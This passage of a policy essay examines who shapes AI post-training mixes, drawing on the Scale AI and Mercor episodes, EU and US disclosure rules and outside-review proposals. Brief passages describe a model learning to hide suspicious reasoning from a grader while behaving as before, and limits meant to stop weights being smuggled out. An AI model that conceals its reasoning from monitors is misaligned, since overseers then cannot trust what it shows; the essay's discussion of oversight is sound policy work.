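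That accountability is weakest in national security, where governments have so far pushed developers hardest. The appeals court excused the Pentagon for giving Anthropic little chance to respond before the designation, reasoning that the matter was urgent because the Iran war began within days of the dispute. A secret order for training tasks would be even harder to challenge, because a court or legislature would first have to learn that it existed.

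## Testing the four views on actual decisions

Developers, vendors, buyers and governments have all influenced some training decisions, so collecting more examples won't settle which of them has effective control. It helps to take one piece of training at a time and ask four questions about it:

1. Who could have stopped this training?
2. Whose replacement would have left it unchanged?
3. Who knew of it?
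4. Who would have to explain it, and to whom?

Refusing to take part does not by itself count as stopping the training. A vendor that turns down an order has not stopped it if another vendor fills the order a month later. The second question is needed because many parties, such as the company that supplies the electricity, can halt a training run without having any say in what it teaches. The third matters because people can't use their power over a decision they have never heard of. The fourth is Bovens's test of accountability.

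The table applies the questions to two environments and to a skill for which nobody ordered one.

| | Spreadsheet environment for business customers | Software-vulnerability environment | Weighing a hard policy choice (no environment) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who could have stopped it?** | The developer's post-training team or executives | The same people; a government could block some sales | There was nothing to stop, but the developer could have started it |
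| **Whose replacement would have left it unchanged?** | Any one vendor's or customer's, and perhaps the team's | Any one vendor's | Almost anyone's |
| **Who knew of it?** | The developer and the vendor | The developer and usually the vendor | Possibly nobody |
| **Who would have to explain it, and to whom?** | The team to its managers; the vendor to the developer | The team to the developer's safety staff; the developer sometimes to governments | Nobody |

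### The two environments

For the spreadsheet environment, the first two questions have different answers. The post-training team could have cancelled the order. But if the head of the team had left a month earlier, a successor would probably have ordered spreadsheet tasks too, because business customers want models that can do them and a program can check the results.

The details of the training depend more on who does the work. Suppose a workbook contains a sales figure that is obviously ten times too large. One expert corrects the figure in the reference answer, while another leaves it alone and adds a warning. Switching vendors would not change whether the model practises on spreadsheets, but it might change whether the model alters a customer's numbers without asking. Anyone using the test therefore has to say whether "this training" means spreadsheet practice in general or these particular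 tasks and graders.

Customers can guess from advertisements that a model received the general training. Kourabi and Patel write that when companies advertise better slides or Excel sheets, the improvement comes directly from additional reinforcement learning. But a finance director who reads such an advertisement won't learn what the model does with a suspicious figure.

Vendors have less control over an environment that teaches a model to find flaws in software, because developers can produce coding tasks without them. Kourabi and Patel describe two published methods. SWE-rebench starts with 450,000 proposed changes to public code and keeps those that make a failing test pass, leaving 21,336 tasks. SWE-smith adds bugs to working code, some written by a language model, and checks that each one breaks at least one test. Neither method targets security flaws specifically, but a developer with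 such a system could probably manage without any one vendor.

The contributing experts may know as little about the purpose of their work as Katya, the Mercor copywriter, did. A programmer who writes down how she found a flaw might reasonably assume she is helping a model repair software. Someone outside the developer is more likely to ask about this environment than about the other two cases, because governments already worry about hacking.

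### The skill nobody ordered

Suppose a town can afford to keep either its maternity ward or its evening buses, and a councillor asks a model for advice. Good advice would set out who loses under each option, identify which forecasts are unreliable, and separate questions of fact from questions of value. A model that was never trained to give such advice might still do it passably, since other training carries over to some extent. But it will probably improve more slowly at this than at skills that have thousands of training tasks of their own.

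A developer can leave a skill out of training without deciding to. If the training mix is 60% coding, 30% office work and 10% mathematics, policy advice has a 0% share, even if no one at the planning meeting mentioned it.

When a skill has been left out of training, the first question becomes who could have started training models on it. A charity could pay retired civil servants to write tasks, but it could not make a developer train on those tasks. The developer could both pay for the tasks and train on them. Replacing the developer's staff would probably not be enough to get the skill trained, because the new team would have the same customers and would still lack an answer key.

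A developer can sometimes train a skill it can't grade by having the model copy good examples. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees said this is more practical than reinforcement learning when good examples are fairly easy to produce but a reliable grader is not. A developer could pay the civil servants for a few thousand pieces of good advice and train its model to imitate that advice.

It might have better reasons for leaving the skill out. Policy advice involves politics, and whoever wrote the examples would influence what many people hear. Training also works better when tasks build on one another. A researcher told Barber and Denain that tasks should be similar and "leverage common skills". That favours adding another kind of office task over starting on an unrelated field, so a skill left out this year may well be left out next year.

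No developer could explain every skill it has omitted, because the list is endless. But if a team considered training the model to give policy advice and decided against it, the team could give its reasons. If the team never discussed the skill, even though its own tests showed that the model was bad at it, Thompson's standard for officials would still apply, because he held people responsible for what they should have known. If nobody had reason to think of the skill, the team has little to answer for.

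Even the first two kinds of omission rarely reach a forum that could ask about them. Courts and legislatures usually respond to events such as a sale or an accident. An omission produces no such event, so someone outside the company has to name the missing skill first. Bookkeepers can see that models are getting better at their work, but the councillor may never learn that a model could have given her better advice.

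### After Meta bought into Scale AI

So far, the answers about replacement have been guesses about what would happen if someone dropped out. But in 2025 and 2026, two large vendors lost major customers at short notice.

In June 2025, Meta agreed to invest $14.3 billion in Scale AI for a 49% stake and hired its chief executive. Reuters' *Exclusive-Google, Scale AI's largest customer, plans split after Meta deal, sources say* (2025) cites five sources who said Google planned to leave. Google had spent about $150 million with Scale AI in 2024 and intended to spend about $200 million in 2025. The 2024 spending was somewhere between 11% and 17% of Scale AI's revenue that year, which Reuters puts at $870 million and Kourabi and Patel put at more than $1.4 billion. Microsoft was also backing away, and xAI wanted to leave.

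Google held talks with several other vendors that same week. The chief executive of Handshake, which recruits people with doctorates and other experts, told Reuters that demand had "tripled overnight". The head of Labelbox, another competitor, expected hundreds of millions of dollars in new revenue by the end of the year. Both were promoting their own companies, but Reuters' sources said that the contracts allowed customers to switch quickly.

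OpenAI's departure is weaker evidence of the effect of Meta's deal. A spokesperson quoted by Metz (2025), in *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal*, said that Scale AI had supplied only a small fraction of OpenAI's data and that OpenAI was already winding down the work. Over the previous six to twelve months, it had concluded that it needed more specialised data than Scale AI could provide. There is some reason to doubt this account, because OpenAI's finance chief had indicated only days earlier that the company would keep working with Scale AI. But Reuters' sources also dated OpenAI's retreat to several months before.

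If that account is right, OpenAI first decided to build models that reason and act as agents, then looked for vendors that could help. One would expect this order if developers decide what to train and vendors follow.

Google's case is closer to an experiment, because Meta's purchase caused Google to act. But Google had already spent more than a year trying to use a wider range of vendors. Its break with Scale AI may also have been incomplete, since Kantrowitz still listed Google DeepMind as a customer in February 2026.

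### The Mercor breach

The breach at Mercor is a better natural experiment, because its timing had nothing to do with the quality of Mercor's tasks or Meta's plans for its models. The attack came through LiteLLM, a widely used open-source library that connects applications to AI services, according to Social Media Today's *Meta pauses all contracts with Mercor after breach*. On 30 March 2026, the hacking group Lapsus$ claimed to have stolen four terabytes of data, including source code and video interviews with experts. Meta paused all its work with Mercor within days, and Mint's *Zuckerberg's Meta reportedly pauses work with Mercor* describes the pause as indefinite.

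The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reports that the breach also led to investigations at OpenAI and Anthropic. Both were still Mercor customers in July, according to Dina's *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (2026), which also lists Google as a customer but describes Meta as a lost one.

Losing Meta did Mercor no visible harm. In November, it raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, double that of a year earlier, according to CNA's *AI training startup Mercor valued at $20 billion in latest funding round* (2026). NDTV's *At 23, Two Indian-Origin Billionaires Double Wealth, Now Worth $4.2 Billion Each* (2026) reports that Mercor's chief executive claimed $250 million in gross sales in the latest month. The documents seen by The Information imply an average of about $102 million a month in the first half of the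 year.

Meta may have done some of the work itself. *Inside the revolt at Meta's Applied AI unit* (Stan, 2026) reports that by June, Meta had drafted engineers in the unit to label data. Meta may have had other reasons for this, but if it meant to replace Mercor, the change was unpopular with staff, who took to calling the unit "the gulag".

The breach did force Mercor to answer to its contractors. Futurism's *Companies Just Learned a Brutal Lesson About Training AI* reports that contractors filed five lawsuits accusing the company of breaking privacy and consumer protection laws. A contractor can sue Mercor over a leaked Social Security number, but she has no comparable way to make Mercor or its customers explain themselves if she thinks her tasks taught a model bad habits.

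### Did any model's skills change?

It isn't known whether either episode changed what a model became good at. Neither Reuters nor Metz identifies a skill that any model gained or lost because of the split with Scale AI, and coverage of the breach has mostly been about stolen data and contracts.

Someone with the right records could check how a model's progress changed after its developer dropped a vendor. Suppose the vendor wrote most of the developer's legal tasks, while a rival developer used a different vendor throughout. In the year before the first developer dropped its vendor, both developers' models gained 12 points on a legal test. In the year after, the first developer's model gained 5 points and the rival's gained 9. Both slowed down, perhaps because the remaining questions were harder. The first model's gain shrank by 7 points and the rival's by 3, so the estimated effect of losing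 the vendor is a gain 4 points smaller.

Outsiders can't do this calculation for Scale AI or Mercor because they don't know which skills each vendor's tasks taught. Google was Scale AI's largest customer, but Kourabi and Patel estimate that Google's post-training for Gemini 2.5 Pro used less than 5% as much computing power as the earlier stage of training on text. A gap in the supply of tasks might therefore have had little visible effect. A gap would have been easier to see at OpenAI, where they attribute 18 months of improvement to post-training alone, but OpenAI bought little from Scale AI.

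The material stolen in the Mercor breach may have helped Meta's rivals, which further complicates the case. Kannegieter reports an alleged asking price of $1 million, less than Mercor pays its contractors in a day. It is unclear how much training data the hackers obtained. If a rival bought some and its model improved, Meta's model would look worse by comparison even if losing Mercor had not harmed it.

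If a careful study found no effect, that would be good evidence that a developer can replace any one vendor, but not that it could do without vendors, since the new vendor might recruit the same experts. Both episodes are therefore much better evidence about who can be replaced than about who shapes a model's skills.

### Where the four views agree and conflict

The four views are partly compatible because they concern different stages. Executives set a direction, such as better office work, often with paying customers in mind. Vendors and their experts specify what good work looks like. Post-training teams select the tasks and decide how much the model trains on each kind. Governments permit or forbid some sales and uses. For example, Google could stop using a vendor without changing its direction, and a government could block a sale without knowing what was in the training rubrics.

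The views disagree about why developers choose one direction over another. If developers really decide, much of the training mix should stay the same when their circumstances change, whereas if buyers decide, it should shift toward the skills they spend money on.

On the buyers' view, developers would soon move much of their training to medicine if hospitals began to spend as much on AI as software companies do. The evidence for this view is mixed, since Anthropic backed coding before customers were paying much for it. Mercor now claims more than 100 customers, over twice as many as a year earlier, and attributes its recent growth to businesses that evaluate and train their own models. Some of these businesses may be doing this because developers neglect the skills they need, which would count against the buyers' view, but others may simply want to own their models.

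Another test would come if developers got a cheap, reliable grader for policy advice. If they then rushed to train that skill, it would show that the lack of a grader had held them back more than any lack of interest. A good grader may not be enough, however, since demand for mathematics may be shrinking even though it is easy to check.

Rivals' choices are the hardest influence to isolate. Kourabi and Patel believe access to the kind of environments Western developers buy played a large part in improving two Chinese models, Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-4.6. This suggests that developers who are behind often train on what has worked for the leaders. The leaders have started to specialise, so they may be freer to choose. A better test would be whether one of them gave up a profitable skill after its rivals had done so. The pauses of 2026 don't provide that test, because OpenAI and Anthropic each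 stopped training after incidents involving their own models.

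## What developers must reveal about training today

An outsider would need to know roughly how a developer divided its post-training to work out whether losing a vendor changed a model's skills. Outsiders can't get that information through the main disclosure laws in the European Union and the United States. European regulators can demand much more information than the public sees, and companies that build products on a model are entitled to more than the public but less than regulators. Some developers also publish information that no law requires.

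### The EU's public summary

Under the EU's AI Act, a developer that has released a general-purpose AI model in Europe since 2 August 2025 must publish a summary of the content it trained the model on. The developer must use the template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), which covers every stage of training, including post-training. It must post the summary on its website when it releases the model. If it later trains the model on new data that changes the answers in the summary, it must update the summary at least every six months.

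Developers that scrape the web have to list the domains that supplied the most content, up to the top 10% of all those they scraped, so website owners can learn a fair amount. If a developer took its spreadsheet tasks from an Excel help forum, as Chi and colleagues did, the forum's address might well appear on the list. If the developer bought 5,000 spreadsheet tasks from a vendor instead, the public might learn only that it had obtained some private datasets containing text.

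The summary also leaves out proportions. The European Commission states that the template "does not require disclosure of the exact mix and composition of data sources". Developers report only the total size of each type of content, such as text or images, by ticking one of three ranges. For text, the ranges are less than 1 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), 1 billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion.

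Suppose a developer trains a model on 15 trillion tokens of text and buys 100,000 tasks, each with 10,000 tokens of instructions and files. The tasks add 1 billion tokens, less than 0.01% of the total. The developer would tick "more than 10 trillion" with or without the tasks, and regardless of whether they taught accounting or hacking.

The model's attempts at those tasks could produce far more text than the tasks themselves. The size estimate leaves out this text because it covers the data as it stands before training, and the model makes its attempts during training. A developer that ran four times as many attempts at each coding task as at each accounting task would not have to reveal this.

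### Where a bought environment would appear

The template has no specific field for environments, tasks or graders, so developers have to fit them into categories for datasets. The Commission defines a dataset as "a single, pre-packaged collection of data". The table gives one plausible reading of where each item would go.

| What the developer uses | Nearest category in the template | What the public would learn |
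|---|---|---|
| Off-the-shelf tasks from a vendor | Private datasets from other third parties | The name, if it is already public; otherwise a general description |
| A code repository licensed from its owner | Commercially licensed datasets | That the developer has such licences, and the type of content |
| Tasks and rubrics that experts write for the developer | Other sources of data | A narrative description |
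| Tasks that a vendor generates with an AI model for the developer | Synthetic data | The type of content and some information about the AI model |
| A working copy of a spreadsheet program | None that clearly fits | Possibly nothing |
| A program that grades attempts | None that clearly fits | Possibly nothing |

The rule for off-the-shelf tasks lets developers disclose less if they keep their use of a dataset secret. They have to name a private dataset only if its use is publicly known or they choose to make it known. Otherwise they describe its content in general terms, such as whether it includes personal data and which languages it covers. "English text written by professionals" would arguably be enough for a package that trains a model to do bookkeepers' jobs.

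Developers also don't have to describe how they choose among the tasks they have. The template's section on data processing asks them to explain how they removed illegal content, but the Commission specifies that the section does not cover "data selection practices, for example to increase the capability of the model". A filter that drops tasks with very low success rates is such a practice, so the public summary would not have to mention it even if it removed most of the accounting tasks.

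The Commission left these things out deliberately to protect trade secrets, including how developers curate their data and train their models. It required specific details only where people need them to exercise their rights under EU law. The interests it lists include copyright, data protection, non-discrimination, scientific research and fair competition. The list does not include a bookkeeper's interest in whether models learn her job this year or in five years.

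Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched for every summary available on 12 January 2026 and found five. None came from a major developer, although several major developers had released updated models since the template appeared. The Commission had not explained how to judge whether a summary is good enough, so Blankvoort and colleagues drew up 242 criteria.

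Their count may be weak evidence of what developers do now. The Commission could not enforce the duty until 2 August 2026, and developers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models that were on the market before August 2025.

### What regulators and customers can ask for

The AI Act requires developers to keep more detailed technical documentation for regulators. Annex XI requires this documentation to include the training methods, the key design choices and the reasons for them, and "what the model is designed to optimise for". Developers must also document where their data came from and how they obtained, selected and filtered it.

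These items come much closer to the training mix. Reinforcement learning optimises a model for high scores from its graders, so a full answer would describe the graders and the work they reward. It would also include the success-rate filter, under selection or filtering. But a developer could reply that its model is designed to score well on automated tests and expert rubrics. That is true of almost every frontier model, and the regulator would not learn from it how much of the training went to coding.

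The Commission also endorsed a voluntary Code of Practice, which includes a form for recording this information. The form covers the main stages of training and the reasons for important design choices, but it has no separate entry for environments. Of the 13 companies in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), seven had signed the whole code by late 2025, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. xAI had signed part of it, and Meta had not signed. Companies that don't sign the code must still meet the Act's requirements in some other way.

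The code encourages signatories to consider publishing some of this documentation, but they must provide it when the AI Office (the part of the Commission that supervises these models) or a national authority requests it.

The AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can request documents and other information, evaluate a model itself and order a developer to correct its failings. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum fine for Anthropic would be about $138 million, based on its 2025 revenue of $4.59 billion.

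This makes the AI Office the closest match to what Bovens calls a forum, because it can question a developer and impose consequences. But it can only ask questions that serve the purposes of the Act, which doesn't set an order in which models should learn skills. If the documentation showed that a developer had trained its model heavily on invoices and not at all on explaining medicines, the AI Office could confirm that the record was complete but would have no obvious grounds to object. Officials must also keep trade secrets confidential, so patients might never hear what the officials found.

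Business customers have a more limited right to information. A company that builds a model into its own product, such as accounting software, is entitled to documentation about the tasks the model is meant for, the type and origin of its training data, and how the developer curated that data. This could help the company decide whether the model suits its product. The developer does not have to reveal how many accounting tasks the model practised on or who wrote them.

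A firm whose staff only use a chatbot doesn't get even that much under these rules. A very large customer could try to negotiate for more, but a confidentiality agreement would probably cover anything it learned.

### California's training data law

Since January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI systems to post high-level summaries of their training datasets on their websites. According to *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), developers must describe the sources of the data, roughly how many data points there are, when they collected the data and how they processed it. They must also disclose whether they bought or licensed any of it, whether it includes personal or copyrighted material, and whether they used synthetic data.

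The most useful requirement here is that developers must publicly explain how the data serves the system's intended purpose. The EU's public summary has no such requirement. A developer could give an informative explanation, such as that it licensed about 4,000 accounting tasks so that its model could close a company's books. But it could also comply by writing that it licensed professional data to make the model more helpful at work, which would tell readers very little.

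Shen and colleagues also list supply-chain details that a developer could disclose, including its vendors, its contracts with them and the pay of the people who produced the data. They don't match any of these three to an existing law. But AB 2013 covers the sources or owners of datasets, so a developer might have to identify a vendor that owns an off-the-shelf package. If the vendor builds tasks to order and the developer owns the result, the developer could perhaps name itself as the owner and leave the vendor out.

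As with the EU's template, it is unclear how much of an environment counts as a dataset. A thousand written instructions with reference answers probably count as one, but a copy of Slack in which a model practises answering colleagues looks more like software.

xAI sued to overturn the law shortly before it took effect, arguing that it would force the company to give up trade secrets and would violate its freedom of speech. In March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued.

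### The federal bill

In March 2026, the Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and the Republican Mike Lawler introduced a national version in the U.S. Congress, the *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026*. In a press release, *Jacobs, Beyer, Lawler Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Promote AI Foundation Model Transparency* (2026), the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs complained that the public generally cannot find out what data foundation models are trained on, or how developers train and test them. AI companies have asked for one national standard so that they don't have to follow different rules in several states, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework* (2026).

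The bill would require the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, to write disclosure rules for large models. A developer would be covered if its model had more than 10 million monthly users, for example, or if training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers would have to publish information about:

- the sources of their training data and how they collected it
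- the size and composition of the data, in broad terms
- the model's intended purposes and foreseeable risks
- the computing power they used to train and run the model
- the model's results on standard tests

"Composition" could include how the data is split between coding, office work and other skills, but the bill's examples are demographic and language information. Its sponsors count reinforcement learning towards the computing threshold, but they define training data only as the data on which a model was trained. That leaves the FTC to decide whether environments and graders are included.

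The bill is stricter than the EU's template about what developers may withhold. They could redact information to protect security or public safety, or to comply with federal law, but would have to identify and justify each redaction. The bill does not list trade secrets as a separate ground. However, a requirement for a "broad description" would let developers be vague without redacting anything.

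The House sent the bill to its Energy and Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced. As of June, LegisLetter's *H.R. 8094* (2026), a page that tracks the bill, still listed that referral as the latest action. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to introduce it again. If it passed, the FTC would still have a year to write the rules, which would apply 90 days later.

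### What developers choose to disclose

The most systematic record of what developers disclose is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities. For the 2025 edition, Wan and colleagues judged 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, each worth one point. They asked companies to submit reports on their main models, and when a company didn't submit one, they searched public documents instead. Two team members scored each indicator separately and settled disagreements, and the companies could then contest the results.

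The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to just under 41. The drop overstates the decline in openness, because 55 of the 100 indicators were new, many of the others had changed, and the team added companies that scored badly. But seven of the nine companies scored in both years did worse, and some had stopped disclosing certain information. OpenAI, for example, no longer named the company that supplied its computing power.

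The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% to 30% in a year, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's own summary. The 2025 edition, published in December, appears to be the latest.

Training data was among the weakest areas. Companies earned an average of 31% of the points for explaining how they acquired their data and 15% for describing its properties. Of the 13 companies, IBM met all five indicators on properties, and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, met two. Three others met only the indicator for total data size, and the remaining eight met none. At most two companies therefore met the indicator for domain composition, meaning how much of the data comes from each subject area.

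No indicator names training environments, but a few come close. Companies can earn points for naming their main sources of new human-written data, publishing the instructions they give the people who write it, and explaining how they divide computing power among teams. The closest indicator is the "capabilities taxonomy", which requires a list of the skills that a company specifically optimised for in post-training. The list would not show how much weight the company gave each skill.

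Seven companies met that indicator: AI21 Labs, Alibaba, Amazon, DeepSeek, IBM, Meta and Writer. Wan and colleagues don't name them in their discussion, but readers can identify them from the scores. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI each earned only one of the four points available for capabilities, for publishing test results, so none of them listed the skills it had trained for.

These results concern models from the first half of 2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, so practices may have changed. Anthropic and xAI may also have scored lower because they didn't submit reports. Companies that did tended to score much better, partly because they used the reports to publish new information. That can't explain the results for OpenAI and Google, which submitted reports but still left out the list of skills.

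Some companies explained why they withheld information. Anthropic answered that the information for 27 of the 100 indicators was proprietary. Google argued that revealing its data sources could help people poison the data by planting material that corrupts a model's training.

IBM's score of 95, the highest in the Index's history, shows that a company can disclose far more. IBM published a rough budget for its Granite 3 8B model, which cost about $10 million in total, including $2 million for post-training and related experiments. But Granite is a small model that anyone may download, and IBM sells it to businesses partly by promising that they can trust it. OpenAI would give competitors much more useful information by publishing the same figures for its best model. IBM's budget also doesn't break down the $2 million by skill.

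Developers usually publish a system card with each major model, which describes the model's abilities, risks and testing. Most cards include a few sentences on training. OpenAI's card for GPT-5, released in August 2025, lists public information from the internet and material from partners, users, human trainers and researchers. According to the card, the model learned to reason through reinforcement learning. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.5, released three months later, also lists data from labelling services and paid contractors.

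A careful reader of the Anthropic card could infer that the company pays outsiders for some of its training data, but not whether those contractors were lawyers writing rubrics for letters to tenants or programmers writing debugging tasks, or how much of the model's training depended on their work.

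## The case for disclosing the training mix

A bookkeeper cannot look up whether the next Claude or ChatGPT is being trained to do her job. No law makes developers publish their training mixes, and the leading ones don't do so voluntarily. The case for disclosure starts from the claim that the mix shapes a model's skills. Developers evidently believe this, since they pay for training environments in the fields where they want their models to improve. People disagree, though, about how well a mix predicts skills.

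Those skills also have to matter to people outside the company, such as workers whose jobs models learn early and businesses whose software models learn to break into. Many private decisions affect outsiders, and nobody expects a supermarket to publish its reasons for closing a branch. But the staff and customers do find out about the closure, usually before it happens, whereas bookkeepers find out about a training decision only when the finished model can do their work.

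Once a model is released, it is too late to question which skills the developer chose to train. A bookkeepers' association can test the model and complain about the results, but without knowing the training mix, it can't ask why the developer chose invoices over medical advice or whether payroll comes next.

The argument also needs a moral premise, that people should have some way to question decisions that seriously affect them. Anyone who accepts these premises has a reason to want someone outside the company to see the mix. But a regulator or auditor could ask questions on the bookkeepers' behalf, so the argument doesn't show that everyone should see it. Disclosure alone also wouldn't make the developer accountable in Bovens's sense.

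Disclosure would help most if it came early. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*, argues that governments and the public should learn about large training runs before they begin, so that schools, job centres and retraining providers can prepare. A job centre could do more with a year's warning that models are being trained to do payroll work than with an announcement of the finished product.

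### Which proposals cover environments

Belfield's list of what developers could share covers only part of what the job centre needs. The list includes the dates of the training run, the computing power, the model's expected abilities and a description of the data for pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. A developer could report all of this without mentioning any environments.

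Other proposals also come close to calling for disclosure of the training mix. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends more openness about how developers acquire data. That might cover purchases from vendors, but not how much training each skill receives. According to Transformer's *We need to know what’s happening with AI*, experts want companies to share benchmark results, forecasts and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. This information concerns what a model can do rather than which skills it was trained on.

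In 2025, METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, advised the US government to prepare to require reports of training runs if circumstances called for them. Such a report might list every training environment or only the computing power used. In October 2026, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication of assessments and openness about redactions, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that METR's approach to investigating incidents includes studying the training conditions that might have encouraged a model's behaviour. Those conditions could include environments and graders, but METR would study them only after something had gone wrong.

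Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has asked AI developers to disclose whether and how they train on the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. A grader can penalise reasoning that looks suspicious, and the model may then learn to hide such reasoning while behaving as before. His request is about how graders work and does not cover how much practice each skill gets.

The "AI 2040" plan covers environments most fully. In its scenario, the United States and China agree to slow AI development. The plan recommends "total research transparency", under which nearly all frontier research would be public, including code, experiments and training runs. Anyone could inspect simulated software and many graders, since they are code. Some datasets would stay secret, however, and a developer might argue that its tasks should be among them.

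### What a disclosure could contain

A useful report could fit on one page. Suppose a developer trains a model on 10,000 tasks and describes them as follows. The computing cost of a coding task is Mechanize's estimate, and the other numbers are hypothetical.

| | Coding | Office work | Software vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Source** | Built in-house from public code | Bought from two vendors | Bought off the shelf |
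| **Grader** | Automated tests | Experts' rubrics | Automated tests that repeat the attack |
| **Number of tasks** | 6,000 | 3,500 | 500 |
| **Cost of obtaining each task** | $500 | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| **Computing for each task** | $2,400 | $1,200 | $24,000 |
| **Total computing** | $14.4 million | $4.2 million | $12 million |
| **Share by number of tasks** | 60% | 35% | 5% |
| **Share by cost of tasks** | 40% | 47% | 13% |
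| **Share by computing** | 47% | 14% | 39% |
| **Exclusions** | Tasks the model never solved | Legal letters, for lack of a reliable grader | Attacks on industrial control systems |

A developer that wanted to play down its work on hacking could truthfully report that vulnerabilities made up 5% of its tasks, while a critic using a different measure could truthfully put the figure at 39%. Office work is the biggest category by money spent on tasks and the smallest by computing used.

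Compute is probably the best single unit, because it reflects how much a model practised, but it doesn't show how much the model learned. Under GRPO, a model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail or all succeed. Suppose 60% of the compute for vulnerability tasks goes on such groups, compared with 20% for the other tasks. Excluding that compute reduces the total from $30.6 million to $19.7 million, and the share for vulnerabilities from 39% to 24%. A disclosure rule could reasonably require developers to report the number of tasks, the compute and the proportion of attempts that taught the model nothing.

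Post-training includes more than reinforcement learning. ChinaTalk reports that Mistral Large 4 got its major gains from reinforcement learning, while Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6 seems to have gained more from copying examples. A report that counted only the graded tasks used in reinforcement learning would describe Mistral's training much better than Xiaomi's.

Choosing the categories takes as much care as choosing the units. "Office work" might mean 3,000 invoices and 500 slide decks, or the reverse, and a bookkeeper would want to know which. She could find out from a list of occupations like the 44 in GDPval, but competitors would also learn more from it.

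Developers can also list the fields they considered and dropped, and how many tasks their filters removed. In this example, a tenants' group would learn that the developer left out legal letters because it had no reliable way to grade them. The group might then offer to help write a rubric.

A rule also has to specify when developers must report. If reports are due with each release, developers will have to write them in their busiest weeks, and the public will hear nothing about models that companies use only internally. Quarterly reports would avoid both problems.

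### Publication, confidential filing and outside review

The developer could publish this table, file it with a regulator or show it to an independent reviewer.

| Route | Who sees the mix | Who can question it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Publication** | Everyone, including rivals | Anyone, but the developer need not answer | Developers have a reason to be vague |
| **Confidential filing** | A regulator | The regulator, within its legal powers | The public has to trust the regulator |
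| **Outside review** | A chosen evaluator | The evaluator, within agreed terms | The developer often chooses the evaluator and negotiates the terms |

The AI 2040 plan shows how far publication could go. Developers would do their research in data centres separate from those that serve customers. Model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), some datasets and some settings would stay secret. Everything else would go into a database from which the public could request information. A limit of about one megabyte a second on outgoing data would make it hard to smuggle out the weights.

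The planners expect outside experts to catch mistakes and hidden agendas that a few government auditors might miss. They also concede that companies might avoid safety research that could make them look bad. They estimate, very roughly, that about 67% of algorithmic progress would leak under this system, compared with 47% if auditors released redacted reports. Publishing a one-page training mix would not require such a system and would reveal far less.

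Confidential filing would keep the details from rivals. Belfield suggests that when publication would be too risky, developers share information only with trusted bodies, such as their home governments. He thinks the burden would be small, because developers already hold the information. Sixteen companies made a similar promise in 2024 when they signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments.

An official who received the table could ask why 39% of the computing went on software vulnerabilities. But an official who worked closely with the defence ministry might then ask whether the developer could raise the share to 50%, and nobody outside the government and the developer would know about either question.

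OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules in September 2026, but Lehane (2026) specified in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that the rules should be "capability-based". A regulator could enforce such rules by testing what models can do, without asking how developers divided their training among skills.

Greenblatt suggested that companies worried about losing trade secrets could disclose training details to several groups without conflicts of interest, such as METR, and that these groups would publish their conclusions. OpenAI had already done something like this for GPT-5 by answering an "assurance checklist". According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the answers made METR more confident that its test results were not misleading. OpenAI asserted, for example, that it had put no direct pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning.

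One person who replied to Greenblatt worried that companies could exploit such an arrangement by wording their answers carefully. The developer in the example could tell a reviewer that it never rewards its model for attacking systems. That would be true if its graders rewarded only repairs, even though repair tasks also give a model practice at breaking in.

A reviewer can guard against this by asking for more than prepared answers. When METR (2025) reviewed an Anthropic risk report, it received existing internal documents and interviewed key employees. For a later report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) read the unredacted version and judged Anthropic's redactions against four criteria. METR (2026) wrote in May that another Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because of weaknesses in a survey on the use of the company's models.

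Outside reviewers can see confidential material and still criticise a developer in public, and they can work with several developers at once. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each provided non-public information and decided which parts METR could disclose. But these reviews concerned risk, and METR had no particular reason to compare how much training went to accounting and how much to coding.

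The three routes would work better together. The developer could publish the share of training compute spent on each broad category of skill, file the full table and its vendors' names with a regulator, and let an independent reviewer read a sample of the tasks and rubrics. Bookkeepers would get a rough warning that models were being trained to do their work, and someone without a stake in the company would check that the warning was accurate.

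### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to employees'. Sam Altman quickly promised the same for OpenAI. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic's evaluators would observe training, speak with staff and examine how the company builds its models.

The first evaluator Anthropic named was the consulting firm Accenture, which already ran a joint business group with Anthropic. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. A firm that earns money helping customers use Claude might hesitate to publish findings that would put them off.

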